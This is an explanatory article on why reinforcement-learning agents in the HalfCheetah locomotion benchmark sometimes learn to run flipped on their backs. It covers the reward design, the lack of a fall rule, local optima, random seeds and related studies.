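# HalfCheetah agents that run on their backs, and how random seeds decide the gait

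## The HalfCheetah task and what it means to be flipped

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner on which researchers test reinforcement learning algorithms. The figure moves in a vertical plane, seen from the side, and a learning program drives its leg joints to move it to the right as fast as possible. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) included it among 31 control tasks. Researchers still use it. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) trained a runner on the current version and found that its movement cycles through about ten recurring phases.

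Many trained agents run on their feet with the head in front, which is the upright gait. Others end up on their backs. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) reported agents that flip over and then wriggle forward upside down with the head trailing, which is the flipped gait. Two runs of the same program that differ only in their random numbers can produce different gaits.

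### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. At each time step the agent receives an observation, a list of numbers describing its situation, and responds with an action. The environment, here a physics simulator, computes what happens next and returns a reward, a number that rates the step. The policy is the function that turns observations into actions. For HalfCheetah it is usually a small neural network; Yasui and colleagues trained one with two hidden layers of 256 units.

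An episode is a series of steps, after which the simulator resets the body to its starting position. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the return, though most algorithms maximize a discounted version, in which later rewards count for less. Plappert and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps ahead counted for about 37 percent of its full value, but they reported the undiscounted sum.

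An agent that only repeats what has worked so far will never find anything better, so it also has to explore. This is commonly done with action noise, which means adding random numbers to each action and observing what follows. With too little exploration, training can get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that scores higher than any slight variation of it but lower than some very different policy.

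Random numbers also affect the network's initial weights and the exact starting position of each episode. A computer generates all these numbers from one starting number, the random seed. Changing the seed changes all of them but leaves the algorithm and the task the same, so researchers repeat an experiment under several seeds (Duan and colleagues used five) before trusting an average.

Algorithms differ in which experience they can learn from. An on-policy method updates the policy using episodes that the current policy has just produced, then discards them. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) limits the size of each update so that the new policy's action probabilities stay close to the old policy's. PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits the update with a simpler calculation and, according to the robotics paper *gait in eight*, is the main on-policy algorithm for legged robots.

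An off-policy method can learn from the experience of other policies, including earlier versions of its own, so it stores past steps in a replay buffer and samples from them repeatedly. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return that follows an action, and shifts the policy towards actions with high predicted returns. NAF (normalized advantage functions) makes the critic quadratic in the action, so a formula gives the best action directly. SAC (soft actor-critic) adds a bonus for keeping the actions random. In the DDPG experiments of Plappert and colleagues, the buffer held 100,000 steps, or 100 full HalfCheetah episodes.

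### The body

The reference description of the task is *Half Cheetah*, in the documentation of Gymnasium, the open-source library that now distributes it. *Half Cheetah* traces the design to P. Wawrzyński's paper "A Cat-Like Robot Real-Time Learning to Run". Duan and colleagues cite an earlier Wawrzyński paper, from 2007, on a walking robot with six degrees of freedom, and the policy still controls six joints.

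The body is half of a four-legged animal, with a torso, a head, one back leg and one front leg. Each leg has a thigh, a shin and a foot, and the policy applies a torque at the top of each segment. The head is fixed to the torso. Published counts of the parts disagree. Gymnasium lists nine parts and eight joints, while *GEP-PG* (2018), a paper on exploration, describes eight rigid links. A model file for the DeepMind Control version, hosted on Hugging Face, contains eight solid pieces (torso, head and six leg segments) and six leg joints.

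In the same file, the torso is a rod one metre long, the whole body has a mass of 14 kilograms, and the head rises at the right-hand end to about 0.24 metres above the torso's midline. Each leg joint has a spring and a limited range. The back thigh, for example, can swing from −30 to 60 degrees.

An action consists of six numbers between −1 and 1, one per driven joint. Each number sets the fraction of that joint's maximum torque that the motor applies. In the DeepMind Control file, a command of 1 produces 120 newton metres at the back thigh but only 30 at the front foot.

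The observation has 17 numbers. Eight are positions: the height of the body, its pitch (the angle of the torso) and the six leg angles. The other nine are velocities: the horizontal speed and the rates of change of those eight positions. The horizontal position is left out by default, which according to Gymnasium can encourage a policy that behaves the same way wherever it is on the track. The policy does receive the pitch directly, so an agent that stays on its back does not do so because it lacks information about its posture.

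Every episode begins close to upright. Gym's older *Half Cheetah* documentation gives the starting state as all zeros plus noise, with up to 0.1 in either direction on each position and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each velocity. The starting pitch is therefore within 0.1 radians, or just under six degrees, of level. If an agent is upside down at step 200, the torques from its own policy and exploration noise flipped it.

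A standard episode runs for 1,000 steps of 0.05 simulated seconds each, or 50 seconds in total, regardless of the body's posture. The reward at each step is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, so the average reward per step is a lower bound on average speed. Yasui and colleagues' agent had an average return of 9,668, so it must have averaged at least about 9.7 metres per second.

### Versions and variants

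The task comes in numbered versions, v0 to v5, all of which run on the MuJoCo physics simulator. According to Gymnasium's version history, v1 raised the episode limit to 1,000 steps, v2 and v4 changed the software that connects the task to MuJoCo, v3 let users adjust settings such as the effort penalty, and v5 added support for fully custom bodies. None of these changes added a check on posture. A different MuJoCo release could change how a body slides or bounces, so numerical results from v1 and v5 may not match exactly.

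Researchers have used most of these versions. Plappert and colleagues ran their experiments on the one from OpenAI Gym, the library that Gymnasium succeeded, with 17 observations and six actions. *GEP-PG* used the same dimensions and the 1,000-step episode. *Exploring reinforcement learning techniques for discrete and continuous control tasks* (2023) describes v2. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) and *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) report results on v3. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) uses v4, with agents trained by SAC and PPO. Yasui and colleagues used v5 and trained their agents with TD3, a refinement of DDPG with two critics.

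Other libraries have their own versions of HalfCheetah, and the task differs as well as the software. Duan and colleagues built theirs in the rllab library, with 20 observations, half the effort penalty and episodes of 500 steps. Their DDPG agents scored 2,149 on average, which should not be compared with 9,668 because the episodes were half as long and the average covers all of training, including the early stretches when the agent could barely move.

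Roboschool, another simulator, has a cheetah with 26 observations. Its reward depends partly on how much the limbs touch the floor, according to *On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search* (2021). That could change how much reward a flipped gait earns, since an agent on its back touches the floor with different parts of its body. Findings about flipping on the Gym cheetah therefore may not apply to the Roboschool one.

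The DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control tasks, has a cheetah with the usual 17 observations and six actions. Its running reward rises in proportion to forward speed up to 10 metres per second, then stays constant (*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, 2026). Some researchers also use backward versions of the walking and running tasks. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) defines these by reversing the sign of the velocity, so that the agent is rewarded for moving left.

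### Upright, flipped and backward

An agent that runs backward is easily confused with one that runs on its back. The two are connected in this task because the body moves in a two-dimensional world.

The model file attaches HalfCheetah's torso to the world through only three joints: one slides along x (left and right), one slides along z (up and down), and one is a hinge that tips the torso within the x-z plane. The hinge's angle is the pitch. The torso can somersault, but it can't rotate about a vertical axis, which is how an animal in three dimensions turns around while staying on its feet.

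The pitch θ is 0 when the body stands on its feet facing right, and in the model file's convention, positive θ tips the nose down. An arrow from the rear of the torso to the head has (x, z) components (cos θ, −sin θ), and an arrow from the belly to the back has components (sin θ, cos θ). The first arrow's horizontal component and the second arrow's vertical component are both cos θ. When cos θ is positive, the head points right and the back points up. When it is negative, the head points left and the back points down, so the body cannot face left with its back up at any angle.

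At 180 degrees, both arrows point the opposite way. The reward depends on which way the body travels along the track, not on which way it faces, so "forward" always means to the right. This gives four combinations of posture and direction of travel.

| Torso | Direction of travel | Leading end | Sign of the speed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, pitch near 0° | Right | Head | Positive (upright gait) |
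| Upright, pitch near 0° | Left | Rear | Negative |
| On its back, pitch near 180° | Right | Rear | Positive (flipped gait) |
| On its back, pitch near 180° | Left | Head | Negative |

An agent that scores well while travelling rear first must therefore be upside down. An agent that trots rear first on its feet moves left and loses reward with every step, so the standard task does not reinforce that gait. The same gait would be correct in the backward-running tasks of *The Laplacian Keyboard*, which is another reason to check the task variant before calling a video of a backward cheetah a failure.

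Real postures fall between these cases, so any label needs a cut-off. A running body pitches up and down with each stride, and a body lying on its back does not settle at exactly 180 degrees, because the protruding head props up one end. *When to Ask for Help* (2022), which uses a modified HalfCheetah, counts the body as flipped onto its back once its orientation exceeds 2π/3 radians (120 degrees). This is stricter than using the sign of cos θ, which changes at 90 degrees, when the torso is vertical.

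### The pitch reading after a full somersault

A turn of 360 degrees puts the body back exactly as it was, but the observation returns to its earlier value only if the software wraps the angle, that is, reduces it to a value within a single turn.

The pitch angle does not appear to wrap around after a full turn. In the DeepMind Control model file the pitch hinge has no limits, and MuJoCo stores a hinge's position as a running total, so a second turn adds to the first. Gymnasium lists the observed pitch in radians with a range from minus infinity to infinity. *Mujoco* (2020), a blog post that reproduces the Gym code, shows that the observation function takes the joint positions, drops the horizontal one and appends the velocities, without wrapping the angle. The source code of garage, a library with a cheetah descended from rllab's, does the same and then adds three coordinates for the torso,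 giving 8 + 9 + 3 = 20 numbers, the size that Duan and colleagues give for their own cheetah.

Another remedy besides wrapping is to replace an angle with its sine and cosine, which are the same at 0 and 360 degrees. Duan and colleagues did this for each joint angle in a different task from the same benchmark, balancing a two-link pendulum, but their description of the cheetah uses plain joint angles.

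An agent that completes one somersault and lands on its feet is upright again, but its pitch reading has changed from about 0 to about 6.28 or −6.28, depending on which way it went over. A standard neural network isn't designed to treat these readings as the same posture. If training has rarely visited such values, the network may output torques that have little to do with running. Rescaling the inputs with a running mean and variance, as Plappert and colleagues did, reduces the difference between the readings but doesn't remove it. The practical harm is harder to judge, since a policy that somersaults often enough could learn to run at the new reading too.

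The HalfCheetah can make full turns. The agents in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, trained to discover many distinguishable behaviours, learned forward flips, backflips and even triple backflips within trajectories of 100 steps. A triple backflip changes the pitch reading by nearly 19 radians.

The same arithmetic applies to half turns. An agent that tips over its nose onto its back ends up with a reading of about 3.14, while one that goes over backward ends up at about −3.14. The posture is the same but the policy receives different numbers, so what it learns about moving on its back after one kind of fall may not transfer to the other. The direction of the roll also matters when the agent gets up. If it rolls back the way it came, it returns to a reading near 0, where every episode starts and the policy has had at least some practice. If it keeps rolling in the same direction,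 it also lands on its feet, but at a reading where the policy may have had none.

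## Why the reward and the episode rules permit a flipped gait

HalfCheetah does not penalize an agent for running on its back. The reward depends only on how far the body moves and how large the motor commands are, and the episode continues to step 1,000 whether or not the body has fallen. Adding a reward for staying upright, or ending the episode after a fall, would greatly reduce the reward from the flipped gait.

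### The reward formula

The reward for one step is

r = (x′ − x) / 0.05 − 0.1 × (a₁² + a₂² + … + a₆²)

Here x and x′ are the horizontal positions before and after the step, 0.05 is the length of the step in seconds, and a₁ to a₆ are the six motor commands. The first term is the forward speed in metres per second. The second is the control cost, the small penalty for effort.

The formula matches the current Gymnasium documentation, which gives forward running a default weight of 1 and control cost a default weight of 0.1. The older page for v4 has the same weights but subtracts the positions in the wrong order, which would reward running left. This is an error in the text, because running right earns a positive reward according to the same page, and the current page has the correct order. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Halfcheetah*, a version of the task that reports each component of the reward separately,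 lists only forward running and control cost.

The formula does not include pitch, height or foot contact, so an upright agent and a flipped agent that travel at the same speed with equally large commands receive the same reward. Turning over does not directly reduce the reward either, because x is the position of the joint that slides along the track, and rotating the torso about its hinge does not by itself change that position.

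Posture can still affect the reward indirectly, through the speed the body can reach and the commands it needs to get there. The control cost has little influence. A full command at any joint, strong or weak, subtracts 0.1 from the reward, so an agent that drives all six motors at full power needs to move at only 0.6 metres per second to offset the penalty.

### From returns to speeds

The speed term in each step is the distance covered in that step multiplied by 20. Over an episode these terms add up to 20 times the distance between start and finish. A standard episode lasts 50 seconds, so the same sum is 1,000 times the mean speed:

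return = 20 × distance − control cost = 1,000 × mean speed − control cost

As long as the commands stay between −1 and 1, their squares add up to at most 6, so the control cost is at most 0.6 per step, or 600 per episode. A return of R therefore implies a mean speed between R/1,000 and (R + 600)/1,000 metres per second. The agent that Yasui and colleagues trained had a return of 9,668, so it averaged between 9.67 and 10.27 metres per second and covered between 483 and 513 metres per episode. The conversion is proportionally less precise for poor agents. A return of 300 could mean 0.3 metres per second with almost no effort or 0.9 with the motors at full power.

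The invented examples below apply the formula to both postures.

| Behaviour | Mean speed (m/s) | Control cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies still, motors off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random commands, no progress | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| Slow flipped gait | 2 | 300 | 1,700 |
| Fast flipped gait | 5 | 300 | 4,700 |
| Upright gait | 5 | 300 | 4,700 |

(The 200 in the second row assumes that each command is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, which makes its average square one third.)

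The upright agent scores 3,000 more than the slow flipped one, so the reward favours running on the feet if that is the faster way to move. But the slow flipped gait still scores far more than lying still. At a control cost of 300, any gait faster than 0.3 metres per second beats doing nothing, so a learning algorithm will reinforce it.

The agent earns 20 points for each metre it covers, whether it strides or dives onto its head. Discounting makes early metres count for more in training, which could favour a quick lunge forward over a slower start that leads to a better run.

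### No rule ends the episode after a fall

An episode can end by truncation, when it reaches its time limit, or by termination, when the simulation reaches a state defined as final. After a termination, the algorithm treats all future reward as zero. According to Gymnasium, HalfCheetah never terminates, so episodes end only at the time limit.

Unlike HalfCheetah, several other environments in the library can terminate an episode. Hopper has one leg and Walker2D has two, and both move only in a vertical plane, as HalfCheetah does. Humanoid is a roughly human-shaped body that moves in three dimensions. The table gives their default termination rules from Gymnasium's *Hopper*, *Walker2D* and *Humanoid*, leaving out checks for extreme or invalid numbers.

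| Task | Permitted torso height | Permitted torso angle | Bonus per step for staying within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Any | Any | None |
| Hopper | Above 0.7 | Within 0.2 radians (11°) of upright | 1 |
| Walker2D | 0.8 to 2.0 | Within 1 radian (57°) of upright | 1 |
| Humanoid | 1.0 to 2.0 | Any | 5 |

A Hopper or Walker2D falling onto its back exceeds the angle limit long before it lands. Humanoid has no angle limit, but a body lying on the ground is below the minimum height. The minimum heights are fairly strict; *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (Qiu, Yang and Cygan, 2026) puts them at 56 to 71 percent of the torso's starting height.

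Gymnasium's documentation also gives Humanoid the goal of walking forward as fast as possible without falling over, while HalfCheetah's goal is only to run forward as fast as possible. It doesn't explain the difference. Researchers who want falls to count in HalfCheetah have to define a fall themselves. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a paper on recovery from unsafe states, does this.

### What a fall costs

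With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward of r per step adds up to a discounted total of about 100r. In the invented example, the upright agent averages 4.7 per step and the slow flipped agent averages 1.7, so at any point well before the time limit, their discounted future rewards are about 470 and 170.

If a fall ended the episode, the agent would earn no further reward, however well it could have moved on its back, and it would never get to practise the flipped gait. Under the actual rules, a good runner that falls loses about 300 in future reward if it can then wriggle at 2 metres per second. An agent that has not yet learned to run loses nothing by falling and may end up earning more.

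Termination discourages falling only if the agent would have earned more than zero by continuing. The bonus in the other tasks ensures this. A Hopper that stands still earns 1 per step, or about 100 in total, and a Humanoid that does so earns 5 per step, or about 500, so both would lose reward by falling even before they learn to move forward. HalfCheetah has no bonus, so an agent that sends random commands and gets nowhere loses about 0.2 per step and would score higher if the episode ended early. Adding only a fall rule could therefore encourage falling at first.

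### What a fall does to the training data

A termination rule also changes which situations the algorithm learns from. Suppose an agent falls at step 50 of every episode and doesn't get up. In HalfCheetah, it spends the other 950 of the episode's 1,000 steps on the ground. If falling ended the episode, the same 1,000 steps would contain 20 attempts at running, each from an upright start.

Researchers in legged locomotion often use termination for this purpose. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to imitate recorded movements, ends an episode early to keep unrecoverable states out of the data, so that the agent learns from fewer steps. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), on four-legged robots, ends it when the robot's base or any part other than a foot touches the ground. One stated aim is to stop policies from exploiting non-upright behaviour. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety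 Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) trains a humanoid to fall safely, so it keeps termination to a minimum and relies on the reward instead.

A long spell on the ground also makes it harder to tell which earlier actions were good. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that walks perfectly for ten seconds, then falls and thrashes about for the rest of the episode. The algorithm judges each action by the reward that follows it, so the penalties for thrashing make the good steps look worse. Ending the episode at the fall removes those penalties. They add that it also prevents the agent from trying other workable ways of moving.

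Qiu and colleagues tested how much the fall rule matters, though on bodies other than HalfCheetah's. They trained 100 simulated robots, designed by an evolutionary algorithm, to walk forward on flat ground. The reward had the same form as HalfCheetah's, forward speed minus a small control cost, with no bonus for staying up. The three conditions differed only in the fall rule. The standard rule ended an episode when the torso dropped below 20 percent of its starting height, a stricter rule set the limit at 50 percent, and the reset-free rule let episodes continue after falls, as in HalfCheetah. They trained each robot with three seeds under each rule, for a total of 900 PPO runs.

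Removing the standard fall rule reduced reward per step by an average of 45 percent for bodies that had evolved for speed on flat ground and 16 percent for bodies that had evolved on uneven terrain. The researchers suggest that the flat-ground bodies were less suited to the states that follow a fall because such states were rare during their evolution. In one illustrative pair of runs, the same body walked when trained with the standard rule but made no forward progress when trained without a fall rule.

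Qiu and colleagues scored all the agents with the same test, so the losses come from training, not from a change in scoring. The family difference also held when they removed the fall limit from the test. Their robots have spherical torsos and move in three dimensions, and the study measured reward, not posture, so it doesn't show how often HalfCheetah agents flip. The results do make it plausible that a missing fall rule can lead to slower gaits even when the reward per step stays the same.

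A stricter fall rule was not always better. Eleven bodies trained under the 50 percent limit lasted fewer than 20 steps on average when tested with that limit. Each episode began with a short drop to the floor, and the torso could fall below the limit before the agent had learned to catch itself. A fall rule has to allow ordinary movement, and a running cheetah pitches and bounces a good deal.

### A humanoid without a height limit

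A Humanoid experiment comes closer to the flipped gait, because the researchers removed a fall rule and watched how the agent moved. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) introduced PPGA in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*. This algorithm searches for many different ways of moving instead of a single best one. It sorts policies into a grid by the fraction of time each foot touches the ground, and searches for a high-scoring policy for every cell. One of its humanoids moved quickly by jumping, with its left foot on the ground 30 percent of the time and its right foot 22 percent.

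The researchers removed the height limit to see what PPGA would find. They told Dharna and colleagues that the agent immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air. Each foot touched the ground close to 0 percent of the time, although the cell at zero for both feet had seemed impossible to fill because a walking body has to touch the ground with something.

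The humanoid's body could always move this way, but the height limit would have ended the episode during the fall, before the agent could earn any reward by using its hips. HalfCheetah has never had such a limit, so its agents have always been able to learn the equivalent gait, running on their backs.

The comparison is limited because PPGA deliberately searches for unusual patterns of foot contact, whereas an ordinary HalfCheetah algorithm only tries to increase the return. The humanoid case is therefore good evidence that a fall rule can keep an algorithm from finding a workable gait, but not that ordinary training would often find that gait without the rule. The account gives no speed for the gliding gait, so it could have been much slower than walking. Dharna and colleagues mention a similar result from an earlier algorithm of the same kind, in which a six-legged robot turned upside down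 and moved quickly without using its feet.

Batra and colleagues also ran PPGA on HalfCheetah, and there too they had to add software to measure foot contact because the standard task did not provide that measurement.

### The DeepMind Control version

The cheetah in the DeepMind Control Suite has a different reward, but it does not depend on orientation either. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, define it for a forward speed v as

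r = max(0, min(v/10, 1))

The reward increases from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 10 metres per second. There is no control cost, and moving left earns 0 instead of a negative amount. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the highest possible return is 1,000. If the speed stays between 0 and 10, the return is 100 times the mean speed. The invented agents at 2 and 5 metres per second would therefore score 200 and 500, whether they ran upright or on their backs.

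The upper limit reduces the incentive to find a faster gait, whereas in the Gym task more speed always earns more reward. The limit matters more in the walking task that *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* describes, where the reward stops increasing at 2 metres per second. An agent that moved on its back at a steady 2 metres per second would earn the maximum reward there, so learning to run upright could not improve its score.

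None of the suite's tasks, including the cheetah's, ends an episode when the body falls. For some other bodies, though, the reward encourages staying up. The suite's Walker earns reward for an upright torso and a minimum height, and its Hopper's hopping task rewards torso height as well as forward speed. *Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) makes the same comparison and notes that the cheetah's reward has no standing component.

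Tassa and colleagues warn that it is easy to write tasks with "cheats", which let agents solve them in unintended ways. They ran several learning algorithms on every task and revised the designs until they were satisfied. They accepted that their humanoid can run backwards or sideways, and present this as useful for studying local optima. For a task to join the benchmark set, at least one agent had to solve it correctly. The cheetah task could meet this requirement with one agent that ran upright, even if agents in other runs ended up on their backs.

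## How early falls can become a fixed way of moving

A HalfCheetah agent can earn reward on its back, but it could earn more by running fast on its feet. Whether it learns to do so depends partly on what it discovers early in training. The best-known account of an agent getting stuck on its back is Alex Irpan's blog post *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018).

### Irpan's video and explanation

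Irpan's post about how deep reinforcement learning fails includes a video of a HalfCheetah agent trained with NAF, an algorithm whose critic is quadratic in the action. The agent flips onto its back and moves forward in that position.

Irpan does not give the agent's return, the number of seeds he ran or a training log. The video is good evidence that NAF can produce a flipped gait, but it does not show how often this happens or how much reward the agent loses by running this way.

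He doesn't say where the video came from either. It is probably his own, since he credits no paper for it and says the robot didn't do what he wanted. He also describes reimplementing NAF at Google Brain, which took six weeks instead of the expected two or three because of software bugs. If the video dates from that period, a bug could have contributed to the gait. But Plappert and colleagues also reported flipped agents, so the gait could have arisen without one.

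Irpan's explanation, which he calls his "best guess", has five steps:

1. While acting at random, the agent finds that falling forward earns more than standing still.
2. It repeats the fall until falling forward becomes a habit.
3. It discovers that one large burst of force produces a backflip, which earns slightly more.
4. It repeats the backflip until that becomes a habit too.
5. It now always ends up on its back, where learning to move forward lying down is easier than learning to get up and run.

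Irpan presents this as a failure of exploration, not as reward hacking. His explanation remains a hypothesis because he shows nothing from earlier in training. Oddly, it would also require the agent to have reversed its direction of rotation between the two habits, since a forward fall tips the nose down and a backflip turns it up. Irpan may be using "backflip" for any flip onto the back.

### How a fall becomes a habit

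A forward fall earns very little. If it carries the body half a metre, the agent gets 10 points, minus a penalty for effort. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving forward steadily at 0.1 metres per second is worth about the same. Falling is therefore attractive only to an agent that can barely move, which is true of every agent at the start of training.

This small advantage can last because, in Irpan's words, "Your data comes from your current policy." If an agent falls onto its back by step 50 of every episode and stays there, a buffer of 100,000 steps contains 95,000 steps on the back, 5,000 steps of falling over and no running. Exploration noise varies the torques of a policy that already falls, so it mostly produces other falls. If one of these is a flip that carries the body further, the algorithm will reinforce it.

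The critic learns from the same data. Its predictions about falling and wriggling improve with practice, while its predictions about running are guesses about situations it has hardly seen. NAF adds a restriction of its own. Its critic has the form

Q(s, a) = V(s) − ½ (a − μ(s))ᵀ P(s) (a − μ(s))

Here s is the observation, a is the action, and μ(s) is the action for which the network currently predicts the highest return. V(s) is that return, and the positive definite matrix P(s) determines how quickly the prediction falls as the action moves away from μ(s). NAF needs no separate policy network, which *Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration* (2016) presents as a simplification. But the formula has only one peak for each observation. If an agent on its back could either push itself along or begin to roll over, and the two needed very different torques, NAF could not predict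 high returns for both and low returns for the torques in between.

In DDPG, the critic's value estimate can peak at several actions. The policy follows the critic's gradient from its current action, so it tends to end up at a nearby peak even when a distant one is higher.

Better data would not necessarily solve this problem. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) describes experiments in a gridworld, a small world of squares, where the researchers computed the exact direction of improvement instead of estimating it from samples. The shape of the objective still made optimization difficult, and making the policy more random led to better solutions. A gridworld is far simpler than HalfCheetah, but the result shows that an algorithm can get stuck even without sampling errors.

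The critic can also strengthen the habit in a way that Irpan does not mention. The value it assigns to a flip includes the reward expected on the back afterwards, which is close to zero at first. As the agent gets better at wriggling, the critic assigns higher values to positions on the back, and therefore to the torques that lead there. The flip itself might earn 10 or 20 points, but the wriggling that follows could soon earn 200.

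### Why getting up can score worse than staying down

A hypothetical agent that wriggles forward on its back for a steady reward of 2 per step has a discounted return of 200. This is because a steady reward of r per step is worth r / (1 − γ), or 100r when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

Suppose that getting up takes 50 steps at −0.5 each, because the motors work hard while the body goes nowhere. If the agent then earns r on every later step, the value of getting up is

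−0.5 × (1 − γ⁵⁰) / (1 − γ) + γ⁵⁰ × r / (1 − γ) ≈ −20 + 60.5r

| What the agent does from its back | Discounted value |
|---|---|
| Keeps wriggling at 2 per step | 200 |
| Gets up, then runs at 5 per step | 283 |
| Gets up, then stands still | −20 |
| Gets up, lies down again and resumes wriggling | 101 |

(The last row assumes that lying down again takes no time.)

An agent that already runs well gains 83 by getting up, but one that has never learned to run loses 220 if it gets up and stands still, and about half the value of its position even if it goes straight back to wriggling. Learning to get up therefore helps only if the agent can also run, and an agent that flips at the start of every episode gets almost no practice at running.

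Getting up is better than wriggling for a reward of 2 per step only if the agent then runs fast enough to earn more than about 3.6 per step. Even if running earns 5 per step, getting up is better only if it takes no more than 78 steps, or just under four seconds.

A higher discount factor would give more weight to the later running. At 0.995, wriggling would be worth 400 and getting up to run about 756, so the advantage would be much larger. The agent would still have to know how to run, and the change can have other effects. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an automated search for better HalfCheetah training settings in which 0.995, 0.985 and 0.98 all gave worse results than 0.99.

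### Escaping at the start of an episode

Irpan's last step compares wriggling only with getting up. But every episode starts with the body upright, so an agent can also stop flipping over, and then it never has to learn to get up.

Suppose the agent takes 20 steps to flip onto its back, earning nothing, and then wriggles for a reward of 2 per step. Its discounted return from the starting position is 0.99²⁰ × 200, or about 164. An upright gait would be better from there if it earned more than about 1.6 per step, much less than the 3.6 needed when the agent is already on its back.

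Reaching 1.6 is difficult because standing still earns 0 and a first clumsy shuffle at 0.5 per step would be worth 50, both far below the flip. An algorithm that makes small improvements to its policy is unlikely to keep either one long enough to turn it into a run. The flipped gait is therefore a plausible local optimum, even though the agent gets a new chance to stay on its feet every 1,000 steps.

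If wriggling on its back earned the agent a reward of only 0.3 per step, flipping would be worth about 25, less than the clumsy shuffle. A flipped gait should therefore be hardest to escape when the agent gets good at it before learning any upright movement.

### Return landscapes

If training locks an agent into one way of moving, poor policies may lie between that gait and a better one. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) looked for such barriers in the return landscape, which maps each setting of a policy's weights to the return the policy earns. Their tasks included HalfCheetah in Brax, a different simulator from MuJoCo.

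One study took pairs of TD3 policies with similar returns and weights θ₁ and θ₂, and tested the mixtures αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ for α from 0 to 1. When the two policies came from different runs, the mixtures passed through regions of very low return. When they came from the same run, the return usually stayed high for all values of α. One HalfCheetah pair came from steps 250,000 and 950,000 of a single run, so that agent's weights seem to have stayed in one connected region for most of its training.

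The researchers also tested 500 pairs of each kind per task. They counted a mixture as collapsed if it earned less than a tenth as much as the weaker of its two original policies. Averaged over the tasks, mixtures of policies from the same run collapsed far less often than mixtures of policies from different runs.

Rahn and colleagues suggest that each run may specialize in one family of behaviours. This would fit Irpan's account, but the low-return valleys between runs could have another cause. Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, along with their connections, reorders the weights without changing what the network computes. Two runs could therefore learn the same gait with their hidden units in a different order, and a mixture of their weights could still perform badly. The researchers did not report posture, and they leave open whether the valleys separate significantly different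 behaviours.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) includes plots for HalfCheetah-v2. Around policies trained with PPO and SAC, the peaks are almost round, and there is much less sign of competing peaks than when an optimizer chooses the torque for every time step directly. Other gaits could still lie well outside the plotted area, because each plot is centred on the solution that the optimizer found and covers a small slice of a space with thousands of dimensions.

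Later work has refined the measurements but hasn't settled what happens on HalfCheetah. *Moments Matter* (2026) proposes a way to steer training away from policies whose returns vary widely after one update, using less computation. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares PPO with evolution strategies, which try out random changes to the weights, on simple control and maze-like tasks. Depending on the measure, the policies from evolution strategies tolerated random weight changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's policies did before they stopped working. How firmly an agent settles on a policy may therefore depend on the algorithm as well as the task.

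### Falls that do not become a gait

Rahn and colleagues also examined how a good policy fails. They chose ten TD3 policies per task that sometimes did badly after one more update. For each, they compared an episode in which the updated policy succeeded with one in which it failed.

On HalfCheetah, failing agents typically kept pace with successful ones until a sudden misstep, after which they earned little or nothing. Some recovered and earned reward at the earlier rate again, so a fall does not always lead to a flipped gait. An agent needs practice to earn a steady reward on its back, and a runner that rarely falls gets little of that practice.

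The recoveries are also relevant to whether an agent can learn to get up. *When to Ask for Help* labels flipped positions in its modified HalfCheetah "irreversible" and lets the agent request a reset to an upright position. That label is part of the task's design and doesn't show that the body can't get up. Rahn and colleagues' agents at least escaped from some low-reward situations, but there is no record of their posture, so it is unclear whether they had been on their backs.

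A training run can also leave a local optimum by getting worse before it improves. *Loss- and Reward-Weighting for Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a HalfCheetah agent trained with Impala, an algorithm that collects experience on many machines, quickly reached an average reward of about 1,000, then sank slowly to −500 before improving again. The researchers call the early plateau a local optimum but do not say how the agent moved, so it could have been a flipped gait, a slow upright one or something else.

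### Over-reliance on early data

In Irpan's account, early habits limit what the agent experiences later. Another possibility is that the agent gets useful experience but can no longer learn from it. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues tested this with SAC agents in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

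In one extreme test, an agent learning to run with a four-legged body collected 100 steps of experience and then updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone. Training then continued as usual, but after almost a million new steps the agent still had not recovered.

Another test checked whether the data or the network was at fault. The researchers trained an agent with nine updates per step, which made it perform poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights, which learned quickly. The failed agent had collected enough useful experience but couldn't learn from it.

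The same may not happen with a flipped HalfCheetah. If the agent's buffer contains only flips and wriggling, a fresh network would have no examples of running to learn from. Running the same test on HalfCheetah would help separate the two explanations. If a fresh network quickly learned to run upright from a flipped agent's data, the old network would be the main obstacle, but if the fresh network learned to wriggle, the data would be the more likely cause.

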